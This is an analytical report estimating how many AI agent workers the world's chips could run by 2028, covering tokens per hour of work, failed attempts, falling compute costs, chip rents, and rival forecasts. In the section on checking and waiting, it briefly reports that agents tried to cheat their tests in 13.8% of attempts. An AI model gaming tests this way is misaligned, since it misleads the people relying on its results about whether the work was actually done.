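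But even the best agent succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts. At that rate, each success would take more than three attempts, or at least 230,000 to 2.3 million tokens per hour of human work. The calculation is crude because it applies one average to projects of very different sizes, and the projects that agents completed were probably the easier ones. Still, it provides no evidence that tokens per hour of human work rise steeply as projects get longer.

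### Which tokens to count

In *AgentDecarbonizer* (2026), 60 agent tasks used between 52,000 and 8.4 million tokens each, and input made up 99.1% of the total. An estimate that counts every token can therefore be about 100 times as high as one that counts only output.

One of the largest projects so far shows the difference. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude rewrote Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in another programming language. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. According to Willison (2026), the work took 690 million output tokens, 5.9 billion tokens of new input and 72 billion tokens of input that the model had already processed. At Anthropic's public prices, it would have cost about $165,000.

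The original program had about 535,000 lines, so Claude generated about 1,300 output tokens per line. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, got a similar result when he had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run (*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, 2026). The agents generated 140 million output tokens for 100,000 lines, or 1,400 per line.

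If a programmer finishes 100 lines a day, the agents would need only 130,000 to 140,000 output tokens to match a day's work, about half the thinking-speed figure. That is probably too low for most programming, because in both projects the agents could check their work against an existing program that did the same job.

Epoch AI's estimate doesn't distinguish between input and output tokens. METR's data give a single total for each run, as the LessWrong post points out, and Epoch AI treated all of it as output. If much of that total was repeated input, each worker would need less computing than the estimate implies, and a chip could support more workers.

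### Failed attempts

An agent that fails half the time needs two attempts, on average, for each success. If Epoch AI's figures describe a typical attempt and half of all attempts fail, one H100e can run 2.4 workers at once instead of 4.9. The range from METR's tasks falls from 1.6–16 to 0.8–8. A central figure of about two is therefore more reasonable than five. The bottom of the range should be lower, at about 0.3, to allow for Dwarkesh Patel's rule and for Milkweed's figure at current rental prices.

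People's working hours also include time spent on failed attempts, so a fair comparison has to include the AI's failures too. Contributors to a contest for training a small language model quickly told METR that each 1% gain in speed took them about 16 hours. Most of that time went into ideas that didn't work, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*.

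Failures can also use more tokens than successes. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real software problems. All eight models solved 230 of the problems, and all eight failed another 100. The models generally used more tokens on the problems they all failed than on those they all solved. The difference was less than half a million tokens for GPT-5 but about 2 million for Kimi K2. The models had no reliable way to recognise a problem they couldn't solve, so they kept opening and editing the same files.

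The number of tokens a task will need is hard to predict, even from how long it takes a person. In the same study, 6.7% of the problems that experts thought would take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average problem they thought would take over an hour. Token use could differ by up to 30 times between two runs on the same problem, though the longest of a model's four runs typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest. An average over many tasks can still help estimate how many AI workers the chips could run, but an average from software tasks is weak evidence of how many tokens law or accounting would need.

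### Checking and waiting

Retrying only helps if someone can tell which attempts succeeded. Agents do part of this checking themselves, and their token counts include it. In *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, Choi (2026) had an OpenAI agent spend 25 hours building a design tool. The agent tested its work at each stage, fixed what failed, and used about 13 million tokens to produce 30,000 lines of code. Choi said the tool was not ready for real use, so someone would still have had to finish it.

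Token counts leave out the work people do to guide and check the agents. Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests and other feedback that kept the agents on track, because agents with a flawed test will solve the wrong problem. In the long projects that Desai and colleagues set, agents often failed because they checked their own work poorly or gave up early. They tried to cheat the test in 13.8% of attempts. If an AI worker needs an hour of supervision for every eight hours of work, it replaces at most seven hours of human labour.

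Agents also spend time waiting for other software, such as a long series of tests. They generate no tokens while they wait, but the software runs on ordinary processors, which a count of AI chips doesn't include. Each of the 20 long projects came with one to eight of these processors.

Four of them also came with a GPU, the type of chip that Nvidia sells for AI, because the work included training or speeding up models. AI workers that do AI research could therefore need much more computing. If one H100e can run two workers, each uses half a chip. A worker that also used a whole H100 continuously for experiments would need three times as much computing in total.

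### Work that no number of tokens can do

METR (2026) points out that if a model can't reach a given score, no amount of spending will be enough. Beyond a certain point, extra tokens may achieve very little. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), raising Claude Opus 4.5's limit from 8 million to 32 million tokens per task barely changed the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate.

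The agents that built Carlini's compiler ran into the same kind of limit. One part of the compiler had to produce code that fit in 32 kilobytes, but its output took up more than 60, so the agents ended up using an existing compiler written by people for that code. Carlini tried hard to fix the size problem and several other faults, but new features and repairs kept breaking parts that already worked.

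## Will an AI worker need less compute by 2028, and what will it cost?

By the end of 2028, an AI worker as capable as today's will probably need about a ninth of the computing power it needs now. But a worker running the best model of 2028 could need more computing power than today's best workers do. One worker costs $10,000 to $15,000 a year to run, assuming the usual price of computing and Dwarkesh Patel's rough rule of a million workers per gigawatt. A chip shortage could make that cost several times higher.

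### How fast a fixed ability gets cheaper

On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August, Dwarkesh Patel said that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. The leading developers' computing power grows four- to fivefold a year, so he reckoned that they could run about 10 times as many workers each year. OpenAI might go from 10 million workers this year to 100 million next year and a billion the year after, all with this year's level of ability.

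Several estimates support the threefold figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three, which put the time for the required compute to halve at six to eight months, but they don't all measure the same thing. Epoch AI's figure is for the compute needed to train a model, which is a poor guide to the cost of running one. In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues studied the cost of running models on benchmarks. They looked at open models separately, to limit the effect of competition on prices, and divided out the falling price of hardware. That left a gain of about three times a year from better software. Of these estimates, this is the closest to what an AI worker needs.

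Prices have fallen much faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost has fallen about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that this is four times as fast as the fall in the price of DNA sequencing.

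Prices can fall much faster in individual cases. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. By mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna could do the same for 0.04 cents, a roughly 725-fold drop (Tabarrok 2026, *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*). That is about 80-fold a year, so this example is a poor guide to the average.

Part of the fall in price comes from chips becoming about 30% more cost-effective each year. The last column of this table excludes that part.

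| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, open models | – | 3 times |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | 5 to 10 times | 4 to 8 times |
| Roodman, five benchmarks | 13 times | 10 times |

The February estimate comes from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), which also explains the savings. Developers can train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a large one, a technique called distillation. Engineers reduce the computation needed to produce each token, and newer models often reach an answer in fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. The cost fell only threefold because each GPT-5.2 token cost almost three times as much.

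The faster estimates are probably too optimistic for AI workers. Distilled models do unusually well on benchmarks but tend to be more brittle, and Epoch AI suspects that models below some size can't be good general agents, however well they are trained. Companies can also cut prices by accepting less profit, without using less compute. A threefold yearly fall is therefore the safer assumption. If the first AI able to do some job cost $50,000 per job, two years of threefold falls would bring that to about $5,600, while tenfold falls would bring it to $500.

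### Why the best workers may not get cheaper

Developers use much of what they learn to build better models rather than cheaper ones. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks was possible only with models that cost more to run.

The compute used to train the best language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. If the compute needed to run a model grows with the square root of the compute used to train it, the best model needs about 2.2 times as much compute per token each year. This rough rule overstates the growth when developers use the extra training compute for more data or reinforcement learning instead of a bigger model.

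Better models also tend to reason for longer. Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to use longer outputs well, so customers pay for the improvement every time they run the model. He compared two charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning model. Using 100 times as much compute to answer raised the model's score on a mathematics exam from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Epoch AI accepts that harder tasks often take more steps, but considers the data limited, partly because OpenAI left the numbers off one axis of each chart. It also thinks the cost of any particular ability falls too quickly for the extra expense to last.

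Context is also growing. The average request on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, has about 6,000 input tokens. A typical request from a coding agent has at least four times as many, and some of Anthropic's and Google's models accept up to a million tokens.

Even so, the best models may not become more expensive to use. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4o cost four to six times less per token than GPT-4 had at its launch, and that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was half the price of Claude 2, although both were better than the models they replaced.

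A worked example shows how much the compute needs of the two kinds of worker could differ. Suppose that at the end of 2026 a worker running the best model uses half an H100e, in line with the central estimate of two workers per chip. One customer keeps that quality of worker for two years, while the compute it needs falls by a factor of three each year. Another always switches to the newest model. For that customer, assume that every year each token takes 2.2 times as much compute, an hour of work takes 1.5 times as many tokens, and better engineering halves the total.

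| Compute per worker | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality as in 2026 | 0.5 H100e | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| Best model available | 0.5 H100e | 0.8 | 1.4 |

By the end of 2028, the second customer's worker uses about 25 times as much compute as the first's. That gap is plausible because Li and Bye's estimates for the chips of 2025 to 2027 already differ by a factor of 11 to 57 between an inexpensive open model and the most capable ones.

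The second row is much less certain than the first because its last two assumptions are guesses. The best worker of 2028 would need only 0.6 H100e if an hour of work took no more tokens than before, but more than 5 if engineers found no savings.

The row that applies depends on when AI becomes good enough for a job. If a model can do the job in 2026, a company could run nine such workers in 2028 with the compute that one takes now. If the first model able to do it comes out in late 2028, every worker will need the best model available then. A better model can still save compute on work that an older one can barely do, as GPT-5.2 did on FrontierMath.

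### Demand is growing faster than supply

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's token use was growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to produce tokens with a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold a year. Epoch based the first figure on the number of tokens Google processes, which had reached 1.2 billion a second, and on an estimate for all AI companies. Both had grown at about the same rate.

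Programmers alone could use a large part of the supply. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey said they used AI every day. If that share of all engineers used as many tokens as staff at Meta or Apple, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens a second. The Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 500 million to 2 billion a second when handling the long inputs typical of agents.

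Ten times as many tokens doesn't have to mean ten times as much computing, because many of the new tokens come from small models, such as those that summarise search results. If users moved each year to models that need a third as much compute per token, 10-fold growth in tokens would take only 3.3 times as much computing, almost exactly what the industry was adding. Agents make these savings harder to achieve, because they use long contexts and people often want the best model for them. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson valued the company's coding-agent use at the prices customers pay. Monthly doubling would mean 4,000-fold growth in a year, so the growth must slow down soon, but it shows how much computing a few researchers will use when their employer owns the model.

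Greater efficiency may even increase total demand for chips. Epoch AI looked at this question in early 2025, when some investors thought efficient Chinese models would reduce demand. Computing became more than a trillion times cheaper between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose from almost nothing to about 1% of US output by 2000, then shrank relative to the economy, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer already had one. Spending on chatbots could follow the same path, but AI that replaces workers would have a much larger market, since wages make up about 60% of US output and computing hardware only 0.6%.

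### What a shortage does to rents

By April 2026, customers had already booked all the AI chip capacity due to open before August or September, and some were subletting parts of their clusters, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Late in 2025, most observers had expected rents to fall steeply as the chips aged. In mid-October, an index of actual rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, or about $24,000 a year, while the median advertised price was $3.53 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

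Dylan Patel says large customers usually pay $10 million to $15 million per megawatt of compute for a year. SpaceX charged Anthropic and Google $25 million to $40 million per megawatt, and he says that at that price SpaceX could recover the cost of its equipment in about a year. If a gigawatt runs a million AI workers, each worker would cost $10,000 to $15,000 a year at the usual price and $25,000 to $40,000 at SpaceX's.

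| Yearly price per megawatt | Cost per worker-year |
|---|---|
| $10–15 million (usual) | $10,000–15,000 |
| $25–40 million (SpaceX's deals) | $25,000–40,000 |
| $50 million (the most Anthropic has earned from one) | $50,000 |

The last row is closer to what an employer would pay, because it includes the developer's profit. Even that amount is half the $100,000 salary that Dwarkesh Patel assumes for an office worker.

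The cost per worker depends heavily on the rule of a million workers per gigawatt. At two workers per H100e, a gigawatt of 2025's chips would run 1.8 million workers, and the usual price would come to $5,600 to $8,300 each. Across the full range of assumptions, the cost runs from $1,400 at 8 workers per H100e to $56,000 at 0.3. These figures are for a worker that runs around the clock, so each 40-hour-a-week job it covers costs about a quarter as much.

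Better chips will lower these costs if the price per megawatt stays the same, because a gigawatt of Rubins provides about 2.8 million H100e, compared with 1.2 million for a gigawatt of Blackwells. Here is what the two workers in the example would then cost per year.

| | 2026, usual price | 2028, usual price | 2028, SpaceX's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same quality as in 2026 | $4,200–6,300 | $200–300 | $500–800 |
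| Best model available | $4,200–6,300 | $5,000–7,500 | $12,500–20,000 |

The price of a megawatt of computing may rise, because suppliers have noticed how much their customers earn. Dylan Patel says memory makers have raised prices quickly and TSMC has raised them slowly. He still expects most computing to rent for less than $20 million a megawatt at the end of 2027, because customers contract for most of it in advance. He thinks OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million a megawatt to get most of the new capacity in 2028.

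### Could an H100 rent for $250,000 a year?

Dwarkesh Patel argued in July 2026 that rents could go much higher than that. If one H100e could run an AI as good as a human software engineer, the AI's work would be worth more than $250,000 a year at current salaries, so the chip should rent for that much. That rent was 15 times the market price in July and is about 10 times the price in October.

He considered whether adding millions of engineers would make each one less valuable. Economists generally find that skilled immigration doesn't lower wages in the long run, because new workers also create new kinds of work, and he thinks the same could be true of AI. But he admits the increase might be too large and sudden for that pattern to hold. He also recognises that people have often wrongly predicted lasting shortages, though chip factories expand more slowly than the mines in the best-known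 case.

Critics reply that he confuses the value of the work with the price of the chip. An engineer's salary shows what the work is worth to an employer, but if several companies offer equally good AI engineers, they will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of providing one. Also, unlike immigrants, AI workers don't spend wages on things that other people make, and they can be copied quickly in huge numbers.

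This objection is a stronger argument against high profits for AI developers than against high rents. Developers that undercut each other still need chips, and if there aren't enough, they will bid the rent up until it takes most of what an AI worker earns. The rent they can pay depends on the least valuable work that is still worth doing. With one engineer per chip, 30 million H100e could match every software engineer in the world, using only about an eighth of the chips likely to be running at the end of 2028. The others would have to do work that pays less, so $250,000 is too high for the typical chip.

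Present prices are also far from that level. With 0.9 million H100e per gigawatt, $250,000 per chip comes to $225 million per megawatt. Dylan Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to earn $70 million to $80 million per megawatt by the end of 2027, or perhaps more. Neither company would keep paying more for chips than it earns from them.

If rents approached the value of an engineer's work, chip owners would use almost every chip they could to run AI workers. Dwarkesh Patel expects uses such as AI-generated short videos to become too expensive. Employers would want more workers than the chips could run, so the hardware would limit the number. At $250,000 per H100e, the best worker in the 2028 example would cost about $350,000 a year, while one of 2026 quality would cost about $14,000. Employers would so keep the best models for the most valuable work and use older or smaller ones for everything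 else, which would let the same chips run many more workers.

If chip rents stay near today's, an AI worker would be cheap enough for almost any office job it could do. But low rents would also be a sign that employers didn't want many more AI workers at that price, either because the models weren't good enough or because companies were slow to adopt them. Chips used for other purposes would then stay in those uses, and the number of AI workers would be well below what the hardware could run.

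## How many AI workers could run in 2028?

By the end of 2028, the world's AI chips could probably run about 200 million AI workers at once. Running nonstop, they could do as much work as nearly 900 million people working 40 hours a week. The number running at once could be as low as 20 million or as high as 3 billion, mainly because it is hard to estimate how much computing one worker will need. The totals below are original calculations unless attributed to a named forecaster.

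### The middle estimate

| Step | Middle value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold by the end of 2028 | 300 million H100e | 300 million H100e |
| Already running | 215–255 million | 235 million |
| Share used for AI workers | 45% | about 105 million |
| Workers per H100e | 2 | 210 million at once |
| Working all week instead of 40 hours | × 4.2 | 880 million full-time jobs |

The fourth step assumes that an AI worker in 2028 will need as much computing as one needs now. Better software will lower that amount, and more capable models will raise it. The middle estimate assumes these effects cancel out, though they may not.

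The last step assumes that enough work can wait for nights and weekends. The blog Strange Loop Canon makes a similar adjustment in its estimate, tripling AI workers' hours because they don't sleep.

### Six other ways to count

The table applies different methods to the same chips.

| Method | Workers at once | 40-hour jobs |
|---|---|---|
| One brain per H100e, at 20% utilisation | 21 million | 88 million |
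| Token capacity, 128,000-token inputs | 84 million | 350 million |
| One million workers per gigawatt | 90 million | 380 million |
| One brain per H100e, at full speed | 105 million | 440 million |
| Two workers per H100e (middle estimate) | 210 million | 880 million |
| Token capacity, 128,000-token inputs, mostly cached | 340 million | 1.4 billion |
| Token capacity, 25,000-token inputs | 1.0 billion | 4.2 billion |

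The gigawatt row uses Dwarkesh Patel's rule and assumes that 45% of the 200 gigawatts expected by the end of 2028 powers AI workers. If Patel meant people working ordinary hours, the 90 million belongs in the last column instead.

The token rows start from Epoch AI's calculation that Nvidia's Blackwell racks, running the open model Kimi K2.6, could produce 6 billion tokens a second with 25,000-token inputs or 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Those racks held about 40% of the world's AI computing power, so all the chips together might have produced 15 billion or 1.25 billion tokens a second. This overstates the output of the older chips, which run such models less efficiently.

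In the middle estimate, the number of H100e grows 15-fold between the end of 2025 and the end of 2028, while Epoch AI's trend implies 39-fold growth in token capacity. A 20-fold increase, between these two figures, gives 300 billion tokens a second for the shorter inputs and 25 billion for the longer ones. Chips that are both installed and running AI workers provide about 35% of that.

If a worker generates 3 million output tokens in an eight-hour day, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate implies, it averages 104 tokens a second. Dividing 105 billion tokens a second by 104 gives 1.0 billion workers running at once, or 84 million with long inputs.

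More generous assumptions about hardware would change these totals less than the choice of method does. If there were 400 million H100e, all installed, and 40% ran AI workers, that would be 160 million H100e running them instead of 105 million. The total in every row except the gigawatt one would rise by about half, but the highest would still be almost 50 times the lowest.

### Why the methods disagree

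The two uncached token rows differ 12-fold because they assume different context lengths, and longer inputs require far more work per generated token. Caching recovers about a factor of four. Real agents depend on caching, so the cached row is the most realistic of the three.

The two brain rows differ fivefold because they use different utilisation rates. The full-speed row gives too many workers if each one needs 10^15 FLOP/s. The token rows already allow for the time chips spend waiting for data.

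The middle estimate assumes that about half of all attempts fail, while the token rows assume that every attempt succeeds. Applying the same failure rate to the token rows would halve them, to 500 million workers running at once for short inputs and 170 million for long, cached ones.

The token rows are also based on a cheap model. Jobs that only the best models can do may cost much more to run. Judging by prices, GPT-5.5 may cost almost four times as much to run as Kimi K2.6, and Li and Bye's estimates imply an even larger gap between cheap open models and the most capable ones.

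The next table shows what happens if each token takes ten times as much chip time.

| Inputs | At once, Kimi K2.6 | At once, ten times as costly | 40-hour jobs, ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 tokens | 1.0 billion | 100 million | 420 million |
| 128,000 tokens, mostly cached | 340 million | 34 million | 140 million |
| 128,000 tokens, no cache | 84 million | 8.4 million | 35 million |

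A better model may recover part of this loss by finishing the job in fewer tokens. If it needed a third as many, the cached row would rise from 34 million workers at once to about 100 million. It could also do work that Kimi K2.6 can't do at all, so a smaller population running the better model may be more useful.

### Which inputs matter most

This table shows how the answer changes when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values. The inputs are listed in order of how much they affect the answer.

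| Input | Range | Workers at once | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers per H100e with today's models | 0.3 to 8 | 32 million to 840 million | 27 |
| Compute per worker in 2028 | 1.4 to 0.06 H100e | 77 million to 1.9 billion | 25 |
| Chips sold | 150 million to 450 million H100e | 105 million to 315 million | 3 |
| Share used for AI workers | 25% to 72% | 120 million to 340 million | 2.9 |
| Installation delay | Two quarters to one | 190 million to 230 million | 1.2 |

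The top two inputs both concern how much computing one worker needs. The first is the amount needed today, which is uncertain because token counts come mainly from software tasks and estimates differ in how they treat input tokens and failed attempts.

The number also depends on how good the workers need to be in 2028. If employers are satisfied with the quality of today's best AI workers, each will need only about 0.06 H100e, and the chips could run 1.9 billion at once. If the work requires the best model available in 2028, each may need 1.4 H100e, and the total falls to 77 million. The range reflects uncertainty as well as two kinds of worker, which will probably both be in use.

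The chips could run 3 million workers if the four largest inputs were all at their lowest values, and 18 billion if they were all at their highest. Neither extreme is likely, because an error in one input will often offset an error in another. Treating the errors as independent gives a range of about 20 million to 3 billion workers at once, or 85 million to 13 billion full-time jobs. The true range could be a little wider because the inputs aren't fully independent. For example, very capable workers would attract more chips and investment.

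### How much the wafer limit matters

TSMC's output limits how many AI workers could run in 2028. If the world's stock of AI chips grows 2.25-fold a year from its 2025 level, as in Dean's forecast for AI 2027, it will reach 230 million H100e at the end of 2028. If it keeps growing as fast as it has since 2022, it will reach 790 million, but that would take far more wafers than TSMC can supply.

With the same share of chips in use and two workers per H100e, the first stock could run about 160 million workers at once and the second about 550 million, or 3.4 times as many. Even with an exact forecast of TSMC's wafer production, an estimate of the number of workers could be wrong by a factor of 20 or more, because compute per worker is uncertain.

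Software progress can also make up for a shortage of wafers. Without the wafer limit, the stock of chips would be 790 million H100e, 2.6 times the middle estimate. The compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls about threefold each year, so one year of that progress would add more workers than removing the wafer limit.

But the supply of wafers limits the number of the best AI workers more than the number of workers that need less compute. Some jobs need the newest model, which developers haven't yet had time to make run on less compute, so the number of workers for those jobs depends mostly on the number of chips.

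### Does the hardware support a billion workers at OpenAI?

Dwarkesh Patel made the boldest published forecast. He suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that OpenAI could go from about 10 million AI workers at a fixed level of ability in 2026 to 100 million in 2027 and a billion in 2028.

This can be checked against figures from his guest, Dylan Patel. OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100e at the end of 2025 and should have at least 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic are expected to take 45% of new capacity in 2027 and 50% in 2028. If OpenAI gets half of that share, and 55 gigawatts are added worldwide in 2028, it would finish that year with about 30 gigawatts. The table assumes it uses 40% of its chips to run workers.

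| End of year | OpenAI's chips | At once, 2026 ability | 40-hour jobs, 2026 ability | 40-hour jobs, best model | Patel's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5.5 million H100e | 4.4 million | 18 million | 18 million | 10 million |
| 2027 | 28 million | 67 million | 280 million | 57 million | 100 million |
| 2028 | 66 million | 480 million | 2.0 billion | 80 million | 1 billion |

The chips could run as many workers of 2026 ability as he forecasts if he was counting full-time jobs. If he meant workers running at once, the chips could run roughly half to two thirds as many as he expects in 2027 and 2028. His forecast is far too high for the best models, because OpenAI could run only enough of them to fill about 80 million jobs in 2028.

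His reasoning is weaker for 2028 than for 2027 because he assumes that a leading developer's computing power grows four- to fivefold a year. In this calculation, OpenAI's grows fivefold in 2027 but only 2.4-fold in 2028, because by then it already has a large share of the world's new chips. To keep tripling its power supply, OpenAI would need about 50 gigawatts by the end of 2028. That would nearly double the number of AI workers it could run, but Dylan Patel considers it a very aggressive goal.

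The forecast of a billion workers also conflicts with Dwarkesh Patel's own rule of a million workers per gigawatt, under which OpenAI's 30 gigawatts would run 30 million. The two figures are compatible only if they describe different kinds of workers. Patel gave the gigawatt rule while imagining an AI as good as a fully automated software engineer. He gave the billion figure while imagining that today's level of AI ability keeps getting cheaper.

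He also thinks it plausible that by the end of the decade a single company will have more AI labour than there are people on Earth. If compute per worker fell another threefold and OpenAI's chips doubled, 2 billion full-time jobs in 2028 would become 12 billion in 2029. The prediction is therefore reasonable for workers with 2026 ability, but it gives little indication of how many of the best workers one company could run.

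### Other forecasts

Two other forecasts use very different methods. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post, estimates how many human-level AIs the first developer to build one could run on its training hardware. *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026) treats AI as extra labour in a standard economic model and assumes one AI worker per H100e.

| Forecast | Year | AI workers | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
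| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | 2027 | 12.5 million | The world's |
| *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* | 2028 | 62 million | The world's |
| Milkweed | 2027 | 1 billion | The world's |
| Dean | Late 2027 | 600,000 very fast copies | 6% of one company's |
| Amodei | 2027 | 50 million | One "country" of AIs |
| *Counting AGIs* | 2028 | 1.8 million or 498 million | One developer's |
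| Cunningham | 2030 | 100 million | The world's |

The lowest worldwide forecast is low because it underestimates the number of chips. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* expects 20 million AI chips in 2028, but companies had already bought that many H100e by the end of 2025. With 235 million H100e running, its method would give about 730 million workers at once. The paper assumes that efficiency gains go into better models until 2028, when companies start using smaller models for routine work and each chip can run 2.5 times as many workers.

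The blog post checks its figure of 6.8 million workers for 2026 in two other ways. Dividing the AI industry's revenue by the cost of a worker gives about 8 million, and dividing the available electricity by 650 watts per worker gives 15.4 million. The revenue estimate isn't independent of the 6.8 million figure, because both assume 100 tokens a second for each worker. If that number is wrong, both are wrong in the same direction.

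Milkweed expected the world's AI chips to match 1% of the world's billion knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and 100% in 2027, if the cost of running models fell tenfold each year. Prices have fallen about that fast, but the compute an AI worker needs has probably fallen more slowly. If that compute falls threefold and 45% of chips are at work, the world could run about 260 million AI workers of 2026 ability at once at the end of 2027. They could fill about 1.1 billion full-time jobs, because they can also run during the hours when people aren't working. Milkweed didn't allow for those extra hours, so its forecast may prove about right even though its assumption about costs was too optimistic.

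In Dean's forecast, the leading company gives AI researchers only 6% of its chips, because more researchers would leave too little computing for their experiments. It runs 600,000 copies, each generating 430 tokens a second, about 50 times the speed of human thought. The copies equal about 31 million people by thinking speed, but only 2.5 million workers if we count 104 tokens a second as one worker. The forecast gives them 1 million H100e, or 2.5 workers per H100e, close to the middle estimate of two. This agreement is partly luck, because Dean assumed specialised chips and a particular model size.

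Amodei uses 50 million as an illustrative size for a "country of geniuses" that might exist around 2027. The world's chips could run close to that many AI workers at the end of 2027 if every worker used the best available model. No single company could run that many with the chips it is likely to have, unless the model needed unusually little compute.

The high estimate in *Counting AGIs* is almost 300 times the low one. The low estimate divides the hardware's speed by 10^15 FLOP/s per brain. It assumes about as much computing power as OpenAI's chips could already deliver at full speed at the end of 2025, so it is a poor guide to what a leading developer could run in 2028. The high estimate scales up an estimate of ChatGPT's output and assumes that better models need no more computing power per token. It also counts every 13 tokens per second as one person. At 104 tokens per second per person,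 it would fall to about 64 million.

Cunningham's figure is 100 million H100e in 2030, but sales trends suggest that the world will pass that number in 2027. Doubling the number of AI workers each year after that is also a cautious assumption. With 2.5-fold annual growth in chips and a threefold annual fall in compute per worker, the number of workers of a fixed ability would grow 7.5-fold each year.

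Even that is far below the rate in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which says the cognitive labour of AI models grows more than twentyfold a year. Growth that fast is possible if running costs fall tenfold a year and the stock of inference chips grows 2.5-fold. But the number of AI workers will grow more slowly than that if part of the fall in costs comes from lower profits, or from small models that do well on tests but can't handle a whole job.

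In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar forecast for AI research. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he imagines a leading developer replacing its few hundred researchers with more than 100,000 times as many AIs, or at least tens of millions. OpenAI's chips could run about 19 million of the best workers at once in 2028, so the forecast is achievable only if those workers need less computing power than expected or the company gives them most of its chips.

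### Compared with the human workforce

About 3.6 billion people have jobs, and roughly 1 billion of them are knowledge workers.

| Case at the end of 2028 | 40-hour jobs | Compared with knowledge workers | Compared with everyone employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | 85 million | 9% | 2% |
| Every worker uses the best model | 320 million | 32% | 9% |
| Middle estimate | 880 million | 88% | 24% |
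| Every worker has 2026 ability | 7.9 billion | 8 times | 2.2 times |

Epoch AI described its estimate of 7 million digital workers for OpenAI as tiny compared with the whole economy. The middle estimate for 2028 is more than 100 times as large, and the low estimate is about 40 times the staff of the world's largest employer.

The AI workers would be unevenly distributed across countries. About 70% of new AI computing power is in the United States, which has a labour pool of 168 million people by Strange Loop Canon's figures. If the workers were distributed like the chips, the American share of the middle estimate would be about 620 million full-time jobs, almost four times that labour pool. Most of these AI workers could work for employers abroad, since their work can be delivered over the internet.

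*AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that AI work may not convert well into human workdays and suggests counting completed tasks or successful research steps instead. An AI that writes as much software as 30 employees but can't run a meeting doesn't replace those employees, and a company may not need that much software.

If every eight hours of AI work required one hour of human supervision, 880 million full-time AI workers would require 110 million full-time human supervisors, more than a tenth of the world's knowledge workers.
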